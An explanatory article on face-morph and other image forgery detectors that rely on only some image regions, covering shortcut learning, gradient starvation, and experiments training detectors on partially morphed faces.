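# Image detectors that check only part of the image, and whether explanations can prove that every region was checked

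## What does it mean for a detector to check only part of an image, and why does it matter?

A forgery detector is a program, now usually a neural network, that labels an image either "attack" (forged, morphed or generated) or "genuine". Developers train it on examples of both, then report how often it labels new images correctly. That figure doesn't measure how much of each image the label depended on. A detector can score very well while relying on a few regions of the image, and it will then miss a forgery anywhere else.

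A detector that checks only part of an image can miss a forgery elsewhere in it. Suppose a passport photograph is genuine except for a forged mouth, and the detector was trained on genuine portraits and on portraits forged across the whole face. The eyes usually gave away the forgeries in training, so the detector learned to rely almost entirely on them. It labels this photograph genuine because the eyes are genuine. Seibold, Samek and colleagues (2018) trained a similar network in *Accurate and Robust Neural Networks for Security Related Applications*. It caught 98% of fully forged portraits but 13% of those in which only the mouth was forged. Reddy and Das (2026) found in *RLDF* that recent detectors also lose accuracy when a forgery covers only part of the face.

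### Face morphs and the shared passport

The forged portraits in the 2018 work were face morphs, each blended from photographs of two people so that face recognition matches it to both. Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues (2019), in *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks*, give an example with a commercial face recognition program that declared a match at any similarity above 0.5. At that threshold, the program wrongly matches two strangers in 0.1% of comparisons. Other photographs of the two contributors scored between 0.75 and 0.94 against the morph, so the program matched both people to it.

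*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the threat with a story. A man wanted by the police hopes to fly abroad but cannot show his own passport. A good friend with no criminal record applies for a passport using a morph of their two faces. The clerk accepts the photograph because it looks like the friend, and the state issues a real passport, which the wanted man uses to travel. Inspecting the passport's paper or chip would not reveal the fraud, because nobody has tampered with the document.

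The same group's *Face Morphing*, from the University of Bologna, explains that the morph must pass two checks for this to work. It must look enough like the accomplice, with few enough visible flaws, that the official at the counter suspects nothing. It must also match both people in the face recognition system at the border gate.

The weak point is when the applicant hands over the photograph. Bologna's researchers report that applicants can upload an image for passport renewal in the UK and visa applications in New Zealand, and that they bring a print in India and most European countries. Either way, the authority does not know what happened to the picture beforehand. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, write that the threat falls significantly if the authority can trust the capture of the photo.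 The German government's *Passports and identity cards* describes a law under which a studio sends the picture straight to the authority over a secure channel, or the applicant has it taken on the authority's premises. The rule has applied since 1 May 2025, according to Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection*. It does not affect passports already in circulation or those from countries that still accept applicants' own pictures.

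Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem* describes a case, reported in September 2018, in which a German activist obtained a passport with his face morphed with an Italian politician's. Ngan and Grother call the prevalence of morphs unknown and say that the cases on record came to light through ordinary border and immigration work.

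Human inspection is a poor safeguard. In an experiment that Scherhag and colleagues described in 2019, observers who had never heard of morphing accepted 68% of the morphs, and a briefing reduced this to 21%. Professionals do not do well either. In the study behind the University of Reading's *Man vs Machine*, border guards judged 64.7% of cases correctly and face-comparison experts 72.6%, where guessing would give 50%. They had a trusted photograph of the person to compare with the suspect one, and did worse without it.

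### One photograph or two

Software detectors work in the same two situations. A single-image detector receives only the suspect photograph and looks for traces of forgery. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine, typically one that the border gate has just taken of the traveller.

Ngan and Grother explain that differential detectors, which use the extra photograph, usually build on face recognition technology and rely more on identity information than on specific flaws in the picture, and that their accuracy is fairly consistent across morphing methods. Single-image detectors do well on morphs from programs whose output was in their training data, but often very poorly on others. Ramachandra (2026), in *R-FLoRA*, also considers the single-image task much harder because there is no trusted reference, but indispensable because only one picture is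 available at many points in border control and enrolment. A first-time passport application is one example.

Which regions a detector uses matters most for single-image detectors. They rely on small local traces, and a detector can use a trace only if it responds to the region that contains it.

### Other forgeries, regions and coverage

Morphs are the clearest early case, but the same difficulty arises with other forgeries. A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head. Reenactment transfers expressions or movements to a face, and attribute editing changes a single property, such as apparent age. Generators also produce whole portraits of people who do not exist. A detector that uses only a few places may still recognize a wholly generated image, since every part of it is artificial, but it can miss a generated element inserted into a genuine photograph.

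A partial manipulation is a forgery that alters one or more regions of an image and leaves the rest genuine. A partial morph is a partial manipulation in which only chosen face regions are morphed. A region is any part of the image that researchers define to suit their purpose. Seibold and colleagues used four regions: each eye with its eyebrow, the nose, and the mouth. Reddy and Das separate the eyebrows from the eyes and add combinations of regions, up to the full face. Neither scheme treats the forehead or the cheeks as a separate region. For images without a face, researchers usually use a regular grid of square cells called patches.

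A detector has region coverage for a stated class of manipulations if it raises an alarm whichever relevant region is manipulated in one of those ways. Saying that a detector "covers the mouth" tells readers little unless the class is also stated, because the detector might respond to a blended mouth but fail on one that an image generator has repainted.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The detector's network gives each image a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the image is labelled "attack". The detection rate is the share of attacks labelled "attack", and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine images labelled "attack". *Face Re-morphing* (Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki, 2026) uses the terms of ISO/IEC 20059, the international standard for morphing attacks. In those terms, BSCER is the false-alarm rate, and MACER is the share of morphs that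 the detector misses, or one minus the detection rate.

A made-up example with ten photographs shows how these change. The five genuine photographs score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and the five attacks score 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.65 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

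Two further measures, the equal error rate (EER) and the AUC, do not depend on the operator's choice of threshold. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms are equally frequent. In the example, that threshold is 0.50, where the detector misses one of five attacks and wrongly flags one of five genuine images, so the EER is 20%. The AUC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random genuine image, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses. The attack scores higher in 22 of the example's 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.88.

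Suppose that the attack with the score of 0.30 is the passport photograph with the forged mouth and that the other four are complete morphs. At the middle threshold, the detector then catches every complete morph and misses the only partial one, which the 80% detection rate doesn't show. If every attack were partial and scored 0.30, each would outscore only three of the five genuine photographs, and the AUC would drop from 0.88 to 0.6.

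The choice of threshold makes this worse. Ngan and Grother describe a passport agency that can investigate only so many flagged applications a day, so it sets its threshold high enough to keep false alarms within that number. A higher threshold, they point out, also lets more morphs through. The extra misses would probably be mostly forgeries in regions that add little to the score. In the example, a threshold that still catches the complete morphs already misses the forgery that scores 0.30.

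### Why an alarm needs less than a "genuine" verdict

An "attack" verdict means that there is a forgery somewhere in the image, so one region with convincing traces is enough to support it, even if the detector ignored the rest. A "genuine" verdict means that there is no forgery anywhere. Finding nothing supports that verdict only if the detector would have raised the alarm had any one of the relevant regions been forged. Region coverage describes this condition, which concerns forged versions of the image that the detector might have received instead.

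Seibold and colleagues' conventionally trained network labelled 95% of genuine photographs "genuine". It also gave that label to 2% of complete morphs and 87% of morphs confined to the mouth. Suppose an officer initially thinks there is a one in 100 chance that a photograph is a complete morph. A "genuine" verdict lowers that chance to roughly one in 4,700. If the officer instead thinks there is a one in 100 chance that only the mouth was morphed, the same verdict lowers it only to about one in 109. The verdict therefore gives the officer almost no evidence about whether the mouth was forged.

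In ordinary image recognition this would be a modest defect. A program that recognises horses by their heads will fail when a tree hides the head, but nobody is hiding the heads to fool it. As long as the photographs in use resemble those in the test, average accuracy is a fair forecast of how often the program will be wrong. A forger, however, chooses where to manipulate the image. If a test set contained 95 complete morphs for every five mouth-only ones, the network would catch about 94% of all the morphs at the detection rates above. But it would catch 13% of the morphs from a forger who alters only mouths. The relevant measure of risk is therefore the detection rate in the worst region. Reweighting the average to match real attacks is not possible, because nobody knows how common morphs are, let alone where on the face the successful ones carry their traces.

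A portrait with only the mouth blended would probably not match two different people, and Seibold and colleagues do not suppose that criminals would submit one. They use partial morphs to represent the work of a professional, who blends the whole face but takes care to leave only a few traces. The detector then has to respond to whichever traces remain. Ngan and Grother note that retouching, or printing and scanning, can remove a morph's flaws partly or completely. If the flaws around the eyes go first, a detector that depends on the eyes no longer has the evidence it relies on, even if the forger knows nothing about the detector. With news or evidence photographs, by contrast, changing one small part of the picture may be the whole purpose of the forgery.

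An operator who sees only a detector's label cannot tell which regions of the image it is based on. Many people hope heatmaps will solve this problem, because a heatmap scores each pixel or region for its part in one decision and so seems to show which regions the detector used. Fraunhofer HHI's *Morphing Attacks* found that conventionally trained networks focus mostly on the eyes, and the institute develops heatmaps like these to make verdicts more transparent to the people who have to act on them.

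## Why does training produce detectors that use only some regions?

Training adjusts a network until its labels match those on the training images, regardless of which parts of each image the network uses. Once a network that relies on the eyes labels every training portrait correctly, more training on the same portraits will change it very little.

### How the learning signal fades

Here, a detector labels an image an attack if its score is above zero and genuine if it is below. Training reduces a loss, a number that is large when the scores are wrong. With two labels, the usual choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), also known as cross-entropy. The margin is the score for an attack and the score with its sign reversed for a genuine image, so a positive margin means the label is correct, and a larger one means it is more confident.

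Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the network's weights in many small steps. Each image contributes to a step in proportion to sigmoid(−margin), which is 1/(1 + e^margin). This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at a margin of 2, and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. An image with a margin of 5 therefore contributes about one seventy-fifth as much as it did when its margin was 0.

Each image has one such factor, which applies to all its regions. Once the traces around the eyes have raised an image's margin to 5, the factor is only 0.0067 for the traces around the mouth too, however little the network has learned about mouths.

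### A detector with two regions

Suppose a detector receives two numbers for each photograph, an eye cue and a mouth cue. Each is positive if the region is forged and negative if it is genuine. The eye cue has strength 1 and the mouth cue 0.25, perhaps because blending leaves fainter traces around the mouth. A genuine photograph is (−1, −0.25) and a complete forgery is (1, 0.25). The detector multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant, the bias. Both weights and the bias start at zero.

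At the first step both images have a margin of 0, so the factor is 0.5 for each. The forgery pushes the weights in the direction (1, 0.25). The genuine image has the opposite cues and the opposite label, so it pushes the weights in the same direction, while the two images' effects on the bias cancel. With a step size of 1 and the loss averaged over the two images, the weights become (0.5, 0.125). This raises the margin to 0.53 and lowers the factor to 0.37, so the second step takes the weights to (0.87, 0.22).

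The mouth weight stays at exactly a quarter of the eye weight from then on. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) proves that in any linear model with this loss, every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Here the two inputs lie on one line through zero, so the weights can't leave that line.

Training accuracy is perfect after the first step. By the time the margin reaches 5, the weights are about 4.7 for the eye cue and 1.2 for the mouth cue. A photograph in which only the mouth is forged has the cues (−1, 0.25) and scores −4.7 + 0.3 = −4.4. The detector classifies it as genuine and assigns an attack a probability of about 1%. Longer training lowers the score further, because the score is always −0.94 times the eye weight, which keeps growing.

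The mouth cue is usable on its own. If the training images lacked the eye cue, the same procedure would have to raise the mouth weight to 20 to reach a margin of 5. With the eye cue present, the mouth weight is only 1.2 when the margin reaches 5.

Adding two partial forgeries, one with forged eyes and one with a forged mouth, both labelled "attack", brings the training set to four photographs. Weights of (1, 4) with a bias of 1 classify all four correctly.

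| Photograph | Eye cue | Mouth cue | Score with weights (1, 0.25), bias 0 | Score with weights (1, 4), bias 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | −1 | −0.25 | −1.06 | −1 |
| Only the mouth forged | −1 | 0.25 | −0.94 | 1 |
| Only the eyes forged | 1 | −0.25 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Both forged | 1 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 3 |

The old weights would also label the images in the table correctly if the operator lowered the threshold to −1. But the scores of the genuine photograph and the mouth forgery would be only 0.12 apart, compared with 2.12 for the genuine photograph and the complete forgery, and the noise in real photographs would easily cover the smaller gap. The loss, rather than correct labelling as such, forces the mouth weight up, because both images keep a strong learning signal until their scores are well apart. The two images differ only in the mouth cue, by 0.5, so a mouth weight of at least 4 is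 needed to put their scores at −1 and 1.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites proofs that gradient training of linear networks on separable data converges to the classifier with the widest margin. For these four photographs, that classifier has weights (1, 4) and bias 1, up to a common scale factor.

The example is simpler than real training. Its detector gets the cues as ready-made numbers, whereas a real network must learn to extract them from pixels, and some are harder to extract than others. The cues have no noise and never vary in strength. The detector is a weighted sum, which can't combine regions as flexibly as a network with hidden layers. Real training also often starts from a network that has already learned another image task.

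### Shortcuts and available cues

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. A shortcut is a cue that works on the training images and on test images of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. The eye cue is a shortcut because it fails when someone forges only the mouth.

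*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect which cue a network uses. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it. The researchers generated data with two cues. One agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the other agreed 85% of the time but was amplified 64-fold relative to the first. Networks relied on the amplified cue more than an optimal classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, but a single hidden layer was enough to produce it.

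The two-region detector fails even though it is linear, and the failure comes entirely from its training data. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the two cues sometimes conflicted, so a linear model could learn how predictive each was. Naive training uses only genuine images and complete forgeries, so the eye and mouth cues never conflict. In other detectors, hidden layers can add a separate bias.

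In another experiment, a standard image network could use the colours of a circle and a square as cues. It relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less predictive. A detector might therefore neglect the mouth partly because it is smaller than the rest of the face, though the experiment did not include faces. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *All Patches Matter, More Patches Better*, attribute generated-image detectors' reliance on a few patches to a similar "lazy learner" effect.

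*Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes availability as much harder to define mathematically than predictivity. It lists competing proposals, including low spatial frequency and how well a simple linear readout can recover the cue before training.

### Simplicity bias

Shah and colleagues defined simplicity in a way they could test. A cue is simple if a boundary made of few straight pieces can separate the classes with it. They claimed that networks can rely on the simplest cue alone and not respond at all to the others, even when the others predict the label equally well.

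In their best-known test, each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph of a vehicle in the other. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four common network types all reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the vehicle halves between images, the networks' scores hardly changed. When they shuffled the digits instead, the scores were no longer related to the class. Yet a network given only the vehicles classified 95.4% of them correctly.

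They also proved a version of the claim for a network with one hidden layer, using data in which one input coordinate separated the classes with a single cut and another needed two. After training, the weights on the second coordinate had barely moved from their random starting values. In a separate experiment, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while every complex cue was always right. The networks still relied on the simple cue and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. Neither averaging several networks nor training on adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors) fixed the problem.

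It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted that the evidence for such extreme bias came from partly artificial datasets, because nobody had a rigorous general definition of a feature. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier measurements and treats the role of the bias as varying between image tasks. Researchers also disagree about what causes the bias. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work in which networks with random weights already favoured simple functions, which suggests that activation functions such as ReLU are responsible rather than gradient descent.

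More training data can overcome the bias toward simple cues. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models training as a search for the shortest total description of the training labels. The total is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to correct its errors, and only the second part grows with the number of images. Suppose a model that uses a simple cue takes 100 bits to describe and one that uses a complex cue takes 1,000. If the complex cue saves a tenth of a bit of correction per image, it gives the shorter total once there are more than 9,000 images. If it saves nothing, the simple cue gives the shorter total no matter how many images there are.

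Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which networks switched from one cue to another correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. The theory treats each candidate model as using a separate cue, but the networks shifted gradually and mixed cues near the switch.

If a forgery detector can label every training image correctly from the eyes alone, learning to check the mouth as well brings no benefit during training, and collecting more images of the same kind shouldn't change that.

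Changing the training procedure may help somewhat. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in successive rounds, pushing each round towards features the earlier ones had not used. Networks from later rounds learned much more about the vehicle-type images that Shah and colleagues' networks had ignored. In a larger test on unfamiliar data, though, groups of networks trained this way did no better than groups whose members differed only in their random starting weights.

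### Gradient starvation

Simplicity and availability help explain which cue a network learns first, and gradient starvation may explain why it often fails to learn the others later. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe frequent features leaving too little learning signal for rarer ones.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved in *Gradient Starvation* that one feature can starve another, meaning that making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. This happens with cross-entropy loss when the two features differ in strength and the network's learning of one is coupled to its learning of the other. The proof assumes two classes and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly during training. The two-region detector shows the same effect when the eye cue cuts the mouth weight from 20 to 1.2.

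Their simplest experiment used points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, nor did another optimiser or several standard forms of regularisation.

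Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on large scores, which keeps margins small and stops the learning signal from fading. It restored the curve. They also tried it on digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in testing. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, with a ceiling of 75% because some labels were deliberately wrong. However, they tuned the method with access to the test conditions, which a developer facing unknown forgeries wouldn't have.

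In the two-region example, this penalty would not make the detector rely more on the mouth relative to the eyes. It makes both weights smaller but leaves their ratio at four to one, because the training images still lie on one line. The coloured digits were a more favourable case because colour contradicted the label in 10 to 20% of the training images, which gave the network direct evidence for shape. A network with hidden layers has more freedom than the linear example, as the restored curve shows, so the penalty might still help a real detector, but it isn't a reliable substitute for training images with genuine eyes and a forged mouth.

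Later work has questioned parts of the account. Hermann and colleagues objected in 2023 that its notion of strength mixes how well a feature predicts the label (predictivity) with how easily a network can extract it (availability). Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, showed that a shortcut can dominate the decision even when spectral decoupling limits the margin, so the drive towards large margins is not the only major cause. They attribute the shortcut's dominance to the share of training images that carry it, combined with the variation among those images. In their small experiment with four clusters of points, the boundary tilted towards the larger clusters when the points were widely scattered, but cluster size made no difference when they were tightly packed.

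The two-region example has no random variation between images, so adding a single forgery that changes only the mouth would eventually make the detector use the mouth. Real photographs vary a great deal, so a few partial forgeries among thousands of complete ones may have little effect.

### Three causes and their remedies

A detector may ignore a region, such as the mouth, because the region's cue is weak. A developer can test this by training a detector on that region alone. If that detector can't tell forged mouths from genuine ones, the developer needs sharper images or a network that extracts finer detail. Training on partial forgeries would increase the weight on a poor signal, making false alarms more likely. With a mouth weight of 4, an error of 0.25 in measuring the mouth cue raises a genuine photograph's score from −1 to 0, the threshold for a false alarm. With a weight of 0.25,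 the same error would raise the score by only about 0.06.

If the detector does well on the region alone but doesn't use it in whole images, the region's cues are probably redundant with cues elsewhere in the image. Shah and colleagues saw this in synthetic data, where networks learned the complex cues perfectly once the simple one was removed. Training on partial forgeries labelled "attack" remedies this by breaking the link between the cues.

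The third possibility is that something unrelated to the manipulation is easier to detect than any forged region. In one of Lim and colleagues' datasets, a small square appears in the corner of 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 and only 5% of the others. The features their network learned fastest concentrated on the square. In forgery detection, the equivalent of the square could be a trace left by the software that produced the forged half of the training set.

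Training on partial forgeries doesn't prevent this, because they usually come from the same software. Suppose the two-region detector has a third cue, a software trace of 2 in every forgery and −2 in every genuine photograph. Weights of 0 on the eyes, 0 on the mouth and 0.5 on the trace label all four training photographs correctly, with scores of −1, 1, 1 and 1. But a complete forgery from a program that leaves no such trace scores −1 and passes. To stop the detector from relying on the trace, the developer has to remove it or make it equally common in both classes.

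Making a morph changes the statistical relation between neighbouring pixels throughout the picture. In 2018, Seibold and colleagues expected a network to use that change instead of visible flaws in the face, so they added blurred and noisy copies of every image, both genuine and forged, to disturb those statistics. They separately used partial morphs to deal with the redundancy between face regions.

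## What happened when face-morph detectors were trained on partly forged faces?

In 2018, Seibold and colleagues tested whether training on partial morphs would make a detector use more of the face. They trained the same type of network in four ways and measured how often each version detected complete morphs and morphs limited to one region.

The researchers collected about 1,900 portraits of different people, some from public face databases and some taken with their own camera, and discarded any that clearly broke passport rules, such as those with closed eyes. They used 80% of the portraits for training, 15% for testing and 5% for validation. Each morph combined two portraits from the same set, so no face in the test set had appeared in training. The network was VGG19, a standard image classifier already trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. It received only the inner part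 of each face, from the eyebrows to the mouth.

A partial morph in this study took one to four of the regions (each eye, the nose, the mouth) from a morph and everything else from a genuine photograph of one of the two people.

### Four training schemes

The training schemes used different mixes of images. The last column of the table is derived from those mixes, with a complete morph counted as having a forged mouth.

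| Scheme | Training images | Images with a forged mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 50% genuine, 50% complete morphs | 50% |
| One-region training | 50% genuine, 10% complete morphs, 10% for each of the four regions morphed alone | 20% |
| Mixed-region training | 50% genuine, 10% complete morphs, 10% each with one, two, three and four regions morphed | 35% |
| Region-naming pretraining | 20% each with zero, one, two, three and four regions morphed | 50% |

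A detector that used only the two eyes could score perfectly in naive training, but in one-region training it would miss the nose-only and mouth-only morphs, which make up 40% of the attacks. To do well, the network has to recognise a forgery in each region without using the others.

Mixed-region training uses more forged material, but it penalizes the network less for ignoring a region. If all combinations of regions are equally common, the eyes-only detector misses only 13% of the attacks, because most combinations include an eye. A detector that ignores only the mouth misses 5%, compared with 20% under one-region training. Seibold and colleagues recognized that a network can correctly label a morph with several forged regions without using all of them.

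Region-naming pretraining penalizes the network for ignoring any region. The network gives four answers for each image, one per region, so missing a forged mouth counts as an error even if it identifies both forged eyes. Half of the images have a forged mouth, so a network that ignored mouths would get that answer wrong half the time. The researchers then replaced the last layer with one that gives a single verdict, "attack" or "genuine". They trained this layer, and more gently the layer before it, on the same images as in mixed-region training. The earlier layers kept what they had learned from naming regions.

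### What each network caught

The paper treats "genuine" as the positive class, so its "true positives" are genuine photographs that the network accepted and its "true negatives" are morphs that the network detected. The results below use the more usual terms.

| Scheme | False-alarm rate | Complete morphs caught | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5% | 98% | 3.1% |
| One-region | 10% | 95% | 7.2% |
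| Mixed-region | 7% | 95% | 6.1% |
| Region-naming | 8% | 99% | 2.8% |

Region-naming pretraining and naive training had EERs 0.3 percentage points apart, which amounts to roughly one face because the test set contained about 285 genuine faces. The EERs therefore give little reason to prefer region-naming pretraining, but the two methods had very different detection rates for morphs confined to one region.

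| Scheme | Left eye | Right eye | Nose | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 25% | 21% | 14% | 13% |
| One-region | 81% | 89% | 79% | 71% |
| Mixed-region | 78% | 74% | 73% | 54% |
| Region-naming | 86% | 93% | 90% | 79% |

The paper reports an average of 20% for the naive network, but that network's four values average 18%. The reported averages for the other three networks (80%, 70% and 87%) match their values.

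All four networks did worst on mouth-only morphs. The network trained on mixed regions did particularly badly, as one would expect if training penalized it so little for overlooking mouths. The network pretrained to name regions still missed about a fifth of these morphs.

Some of the improvement may have come from flagging more images of every kind. The networks trained on partial morphs wrongly flagged between 7% and 10% of genuine photographs, compared with 5% for the naive network. But that small increase is unlikely to explain why detection of mouth-only morphs rose from 13% to 79%. The naive network had probably learned a little about mouths, because otherwise it would have flagged mouth-only morphs about as often as genuine photographs, or 5% of the time, rather than 13%.

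The EER of 2.8% and the detection rates of 79 to 93% presumably come from different thresholds, because the region-naming network had a false-alarm rate of 8% at its default threshold. Raising the threshold until false alarms fell to 2.8% would lower the detection rates for one-region morphs below those in the table, but the paper does not report by how much.

Training on partial morphs also made the networks harder to fool with very small changes to an image's pixels, and region-naming pretraining helped most.

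### Why two of the schemes lost accuracy

One-region and mixed-region training roughly doubled the EER. Seibold and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a partial morph shares much of its content with genuine photographs, so the two are harder to tell apart. They also point out that one-region training shows the network fewer forged traces, since half of the images must be genuine and most of the others contain only one forged region. The results fit this explanation. The EER was highest when 20% of the training images had a forged mouth, lower at 35%, and lowest in the two schemes with 50%.

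The labels probably matter as well. If a photograph with a forged mouth is labelled only "attack", the label doesn't show where the forgery is. The network has to learn from many other images that the genuine eyes and nose aren't the reason for the label. Region labels identify the forged parts directly.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because region-naming pretraining changed the labels, supplied more forged regions and added a stage of training all at once. Its final stage used the same images as mixed-region training, so those images can't account for its lower EER or for the rise in mouth detection from 54% to 79%. The pretraining must account for most of that gain, but testing whether naming the regions was the important part would require another network, trained on the same pretraining images with only "attack" and "genuine" as labels.

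### An ignored region or an unfamiliar mixture?

The naive network caught only 21 to 25% of the morphs with a forged eye, although a network that relies on the eyes should do well on them. Ignoring regions therefore can't fully explain its results, and its 13% doesn't prove that it ignored the mouth.

Naive training includes no partly forged faces, so it does not determine how much a forged left eye should count against a genuine right eye, nose and mouth. The network may respond strongly to the forged eye and still classify the face as genuine because the other regions outweigh it.

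Seibold and colleagues think this is what happened with the eyes. Their heatmaps suggested that the network responded to the forged eye, and they tentatively concluded that its model of forged eyes was better than the detection rates implied. For the nose and mouth, much of the response in the heatmaps was outside the forged region. From this and the low detection rates, they tentatively concluded that the network had learned only a weak model of those regions.

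Measurements the group made in 2021 provide a check on the second conclusion without showing the network any unfamiliar mixtures. Using a smaller network from the same family, the group examined single neurons at the end of the part that extracts features, and measured how well each neuron alone could separate genuine photographs from complete morphs. In the naive network, the best of these neurons in the eye areas had an EER of about 7%, and the best near the mouth about 21%. With region-naming pretraining, the EER for the eyes hardly changed and the EER for the mouth fell to about 15%. Each neuron responds to a fairly large part of the face, so "near the mouth" is only approximate. Still, the naive network's evidence from the mouth was much weaker than its evidence from the eyes.

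The mouth-only detection rate of 13% probably has both causes, so I would not use it to estimate how little the network had learned about mouths. It would have helped if the 2018 test had included morphs of only the two eyes. If the naive network had caught most of those, that would have shown that the genuine nose and mouth had little influence on its classification. The cause makes no difference to region coverage, because the network misses the forged mouth either way, but it does affect the remedy, since a network that already responds to a region may only need to learn how to weigh it against the others.

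The other networks' successes are open to a similar question. Training on partial morphs could teach a network to recognise the mixture itself, for example a mismatch between a genuine eye and a forged one, or some trace at the border of the inserted region. Seibold and colleagues suspected from the region-naming network's heatmaps that it compared regions with one another. It can't rely only on such comparisons, because it also caught 99% of complete morphs, in which all four regions are forged. But the partial morphs in the test used the same four regions and the same software as those in training. The rates of 79 to 93% therefore establish coverage only for forgeries of that kind, and not for a forged cheek or a mouth altered with a different program.

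### Does using more regions help against retouched morphs?

Seibold, Samek and colleagues (2020) make a broader claim for the training schemes in the journal version of the study, *Accurate and robust neural networks for face morphing attack detection*. They compare a naive network to one that recognises a rooster only by its red comb and wattle. They write that the improved training forces networks to develop and use reliable models of every region, and they call this redundancy "of crucial importance" for security. If a forger removes the traces of forgery from one region, such a network can still find them in another.

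However, retouching often changes the whole face at once. In *Style Your Face Morph and Improve Your Face Morphing Attack Detector*, Seibold, Hilsmann and Eisert (2020) tested the naive and region-naming networks on morphs processed in several ways. One process restored the fine skin detail and sharp edges that blending tends to remove. The others sharpened the image or adjusted its contrast. In the first round, the networks trained only on unprocessed morphs. For the second, the researchers replaced half of those morphs with detail-restored ones. The table shows the share of morphs each network missed.

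| Morphs in the test | Naive, first round | Region-naming, first round | Naive, second round | Region-naming, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Detail restored | 30.7% | 27.1% | 7.2% | 3.4% |
| Sharpened | 3.1% | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| Contrast adjusted | 32.5% | 29.1% | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| Detail restored and contrast adjusted | 72.6% | 62.9% | 29.9% | 6.4% |

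In the first round, region-naming pretraining gave little protection. Its small advantage on contrast-adjusted morphs disappeared when the researchers set stricter thresholds, so that each network missed only 5% of those morphs. At these thresholds, the region-naming network wrongly flagged 51.3% of genuine photographs, compared with 45.4% for the naive network. A process that changes the whole face weakens the traces in every region at once, so checking more regions may add little.

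The second round was much more favourable to the region-naming network. Neither network had trained on contrast-adjusted morphs, but the region-naming network missed only 6.4% of the morphs with both restored detail and adjusted contrast, while the naive network missed 29.9%. Their false-alarm rates were nearly the same, at 1.8% and 1.5% respectively. Region-naming pretraining seems to have helped the network apply what it learned from the new training images more widely, although the experiment does not show why.

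Compression can also remove traces of morphing, and passport chips store photographs in heavily compressed form. The group's page at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, *Detection of Face Morphing Attacks*, reports that its networks still detected morphs after compression had made the traces unrecognisable to a human inspector. It gives no detection rates and doesn't compare how well the training schemes handled compression.

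### Later uses of region-wise training

The group trained both kinds of network again for its 2021 work on single neurons. The naive network had an EER of 1.4% and the region-naming network 1.8%, whereas in 2018 the region-naming network had the lower EER. The differences in both years are small, and together they suggest that region-naming pretraining has little effect on ordinary accuracy.

By then the group's main interest had moved from detecting morphs to showing an inspector where the traces are. Seibold, Hilsmann and Eisert (2021), in *Focused LRP*, cite the earlier training method as forcing a network to use all four regions, but warn that ordinary heatmaps of the resulting network are hard to interpret. Partial morphs were useful here too, because the researchers knew exactly which regions were forged and could check whether a heatmap marked them. *Explainable Visualization for Morphing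 Attack Detection* also adapts a VGG network to detect morphs and applies heatmaps to it, but does not repeat the comparison of training schemes.

Other researchers have changed the training signal in different ways. *PW-MAD* (2021) adds a label for every pixel to the label for the whole image. These labels are much finer than region labels, but a network can learn from them to tell forged regions from genuine ones within the same face only if the training set includes partly forged faces. *SelfMAD* (2025) uses self-supervised learning, which typically trains a network on artificially generated or altered samples to make it sensitive to subtle irregularities. Both methods mainly aim to make detectors generalize better, for instance to morphs from unfamiliar software. A detector could do so and still rely on the eyes instead of checking every region.

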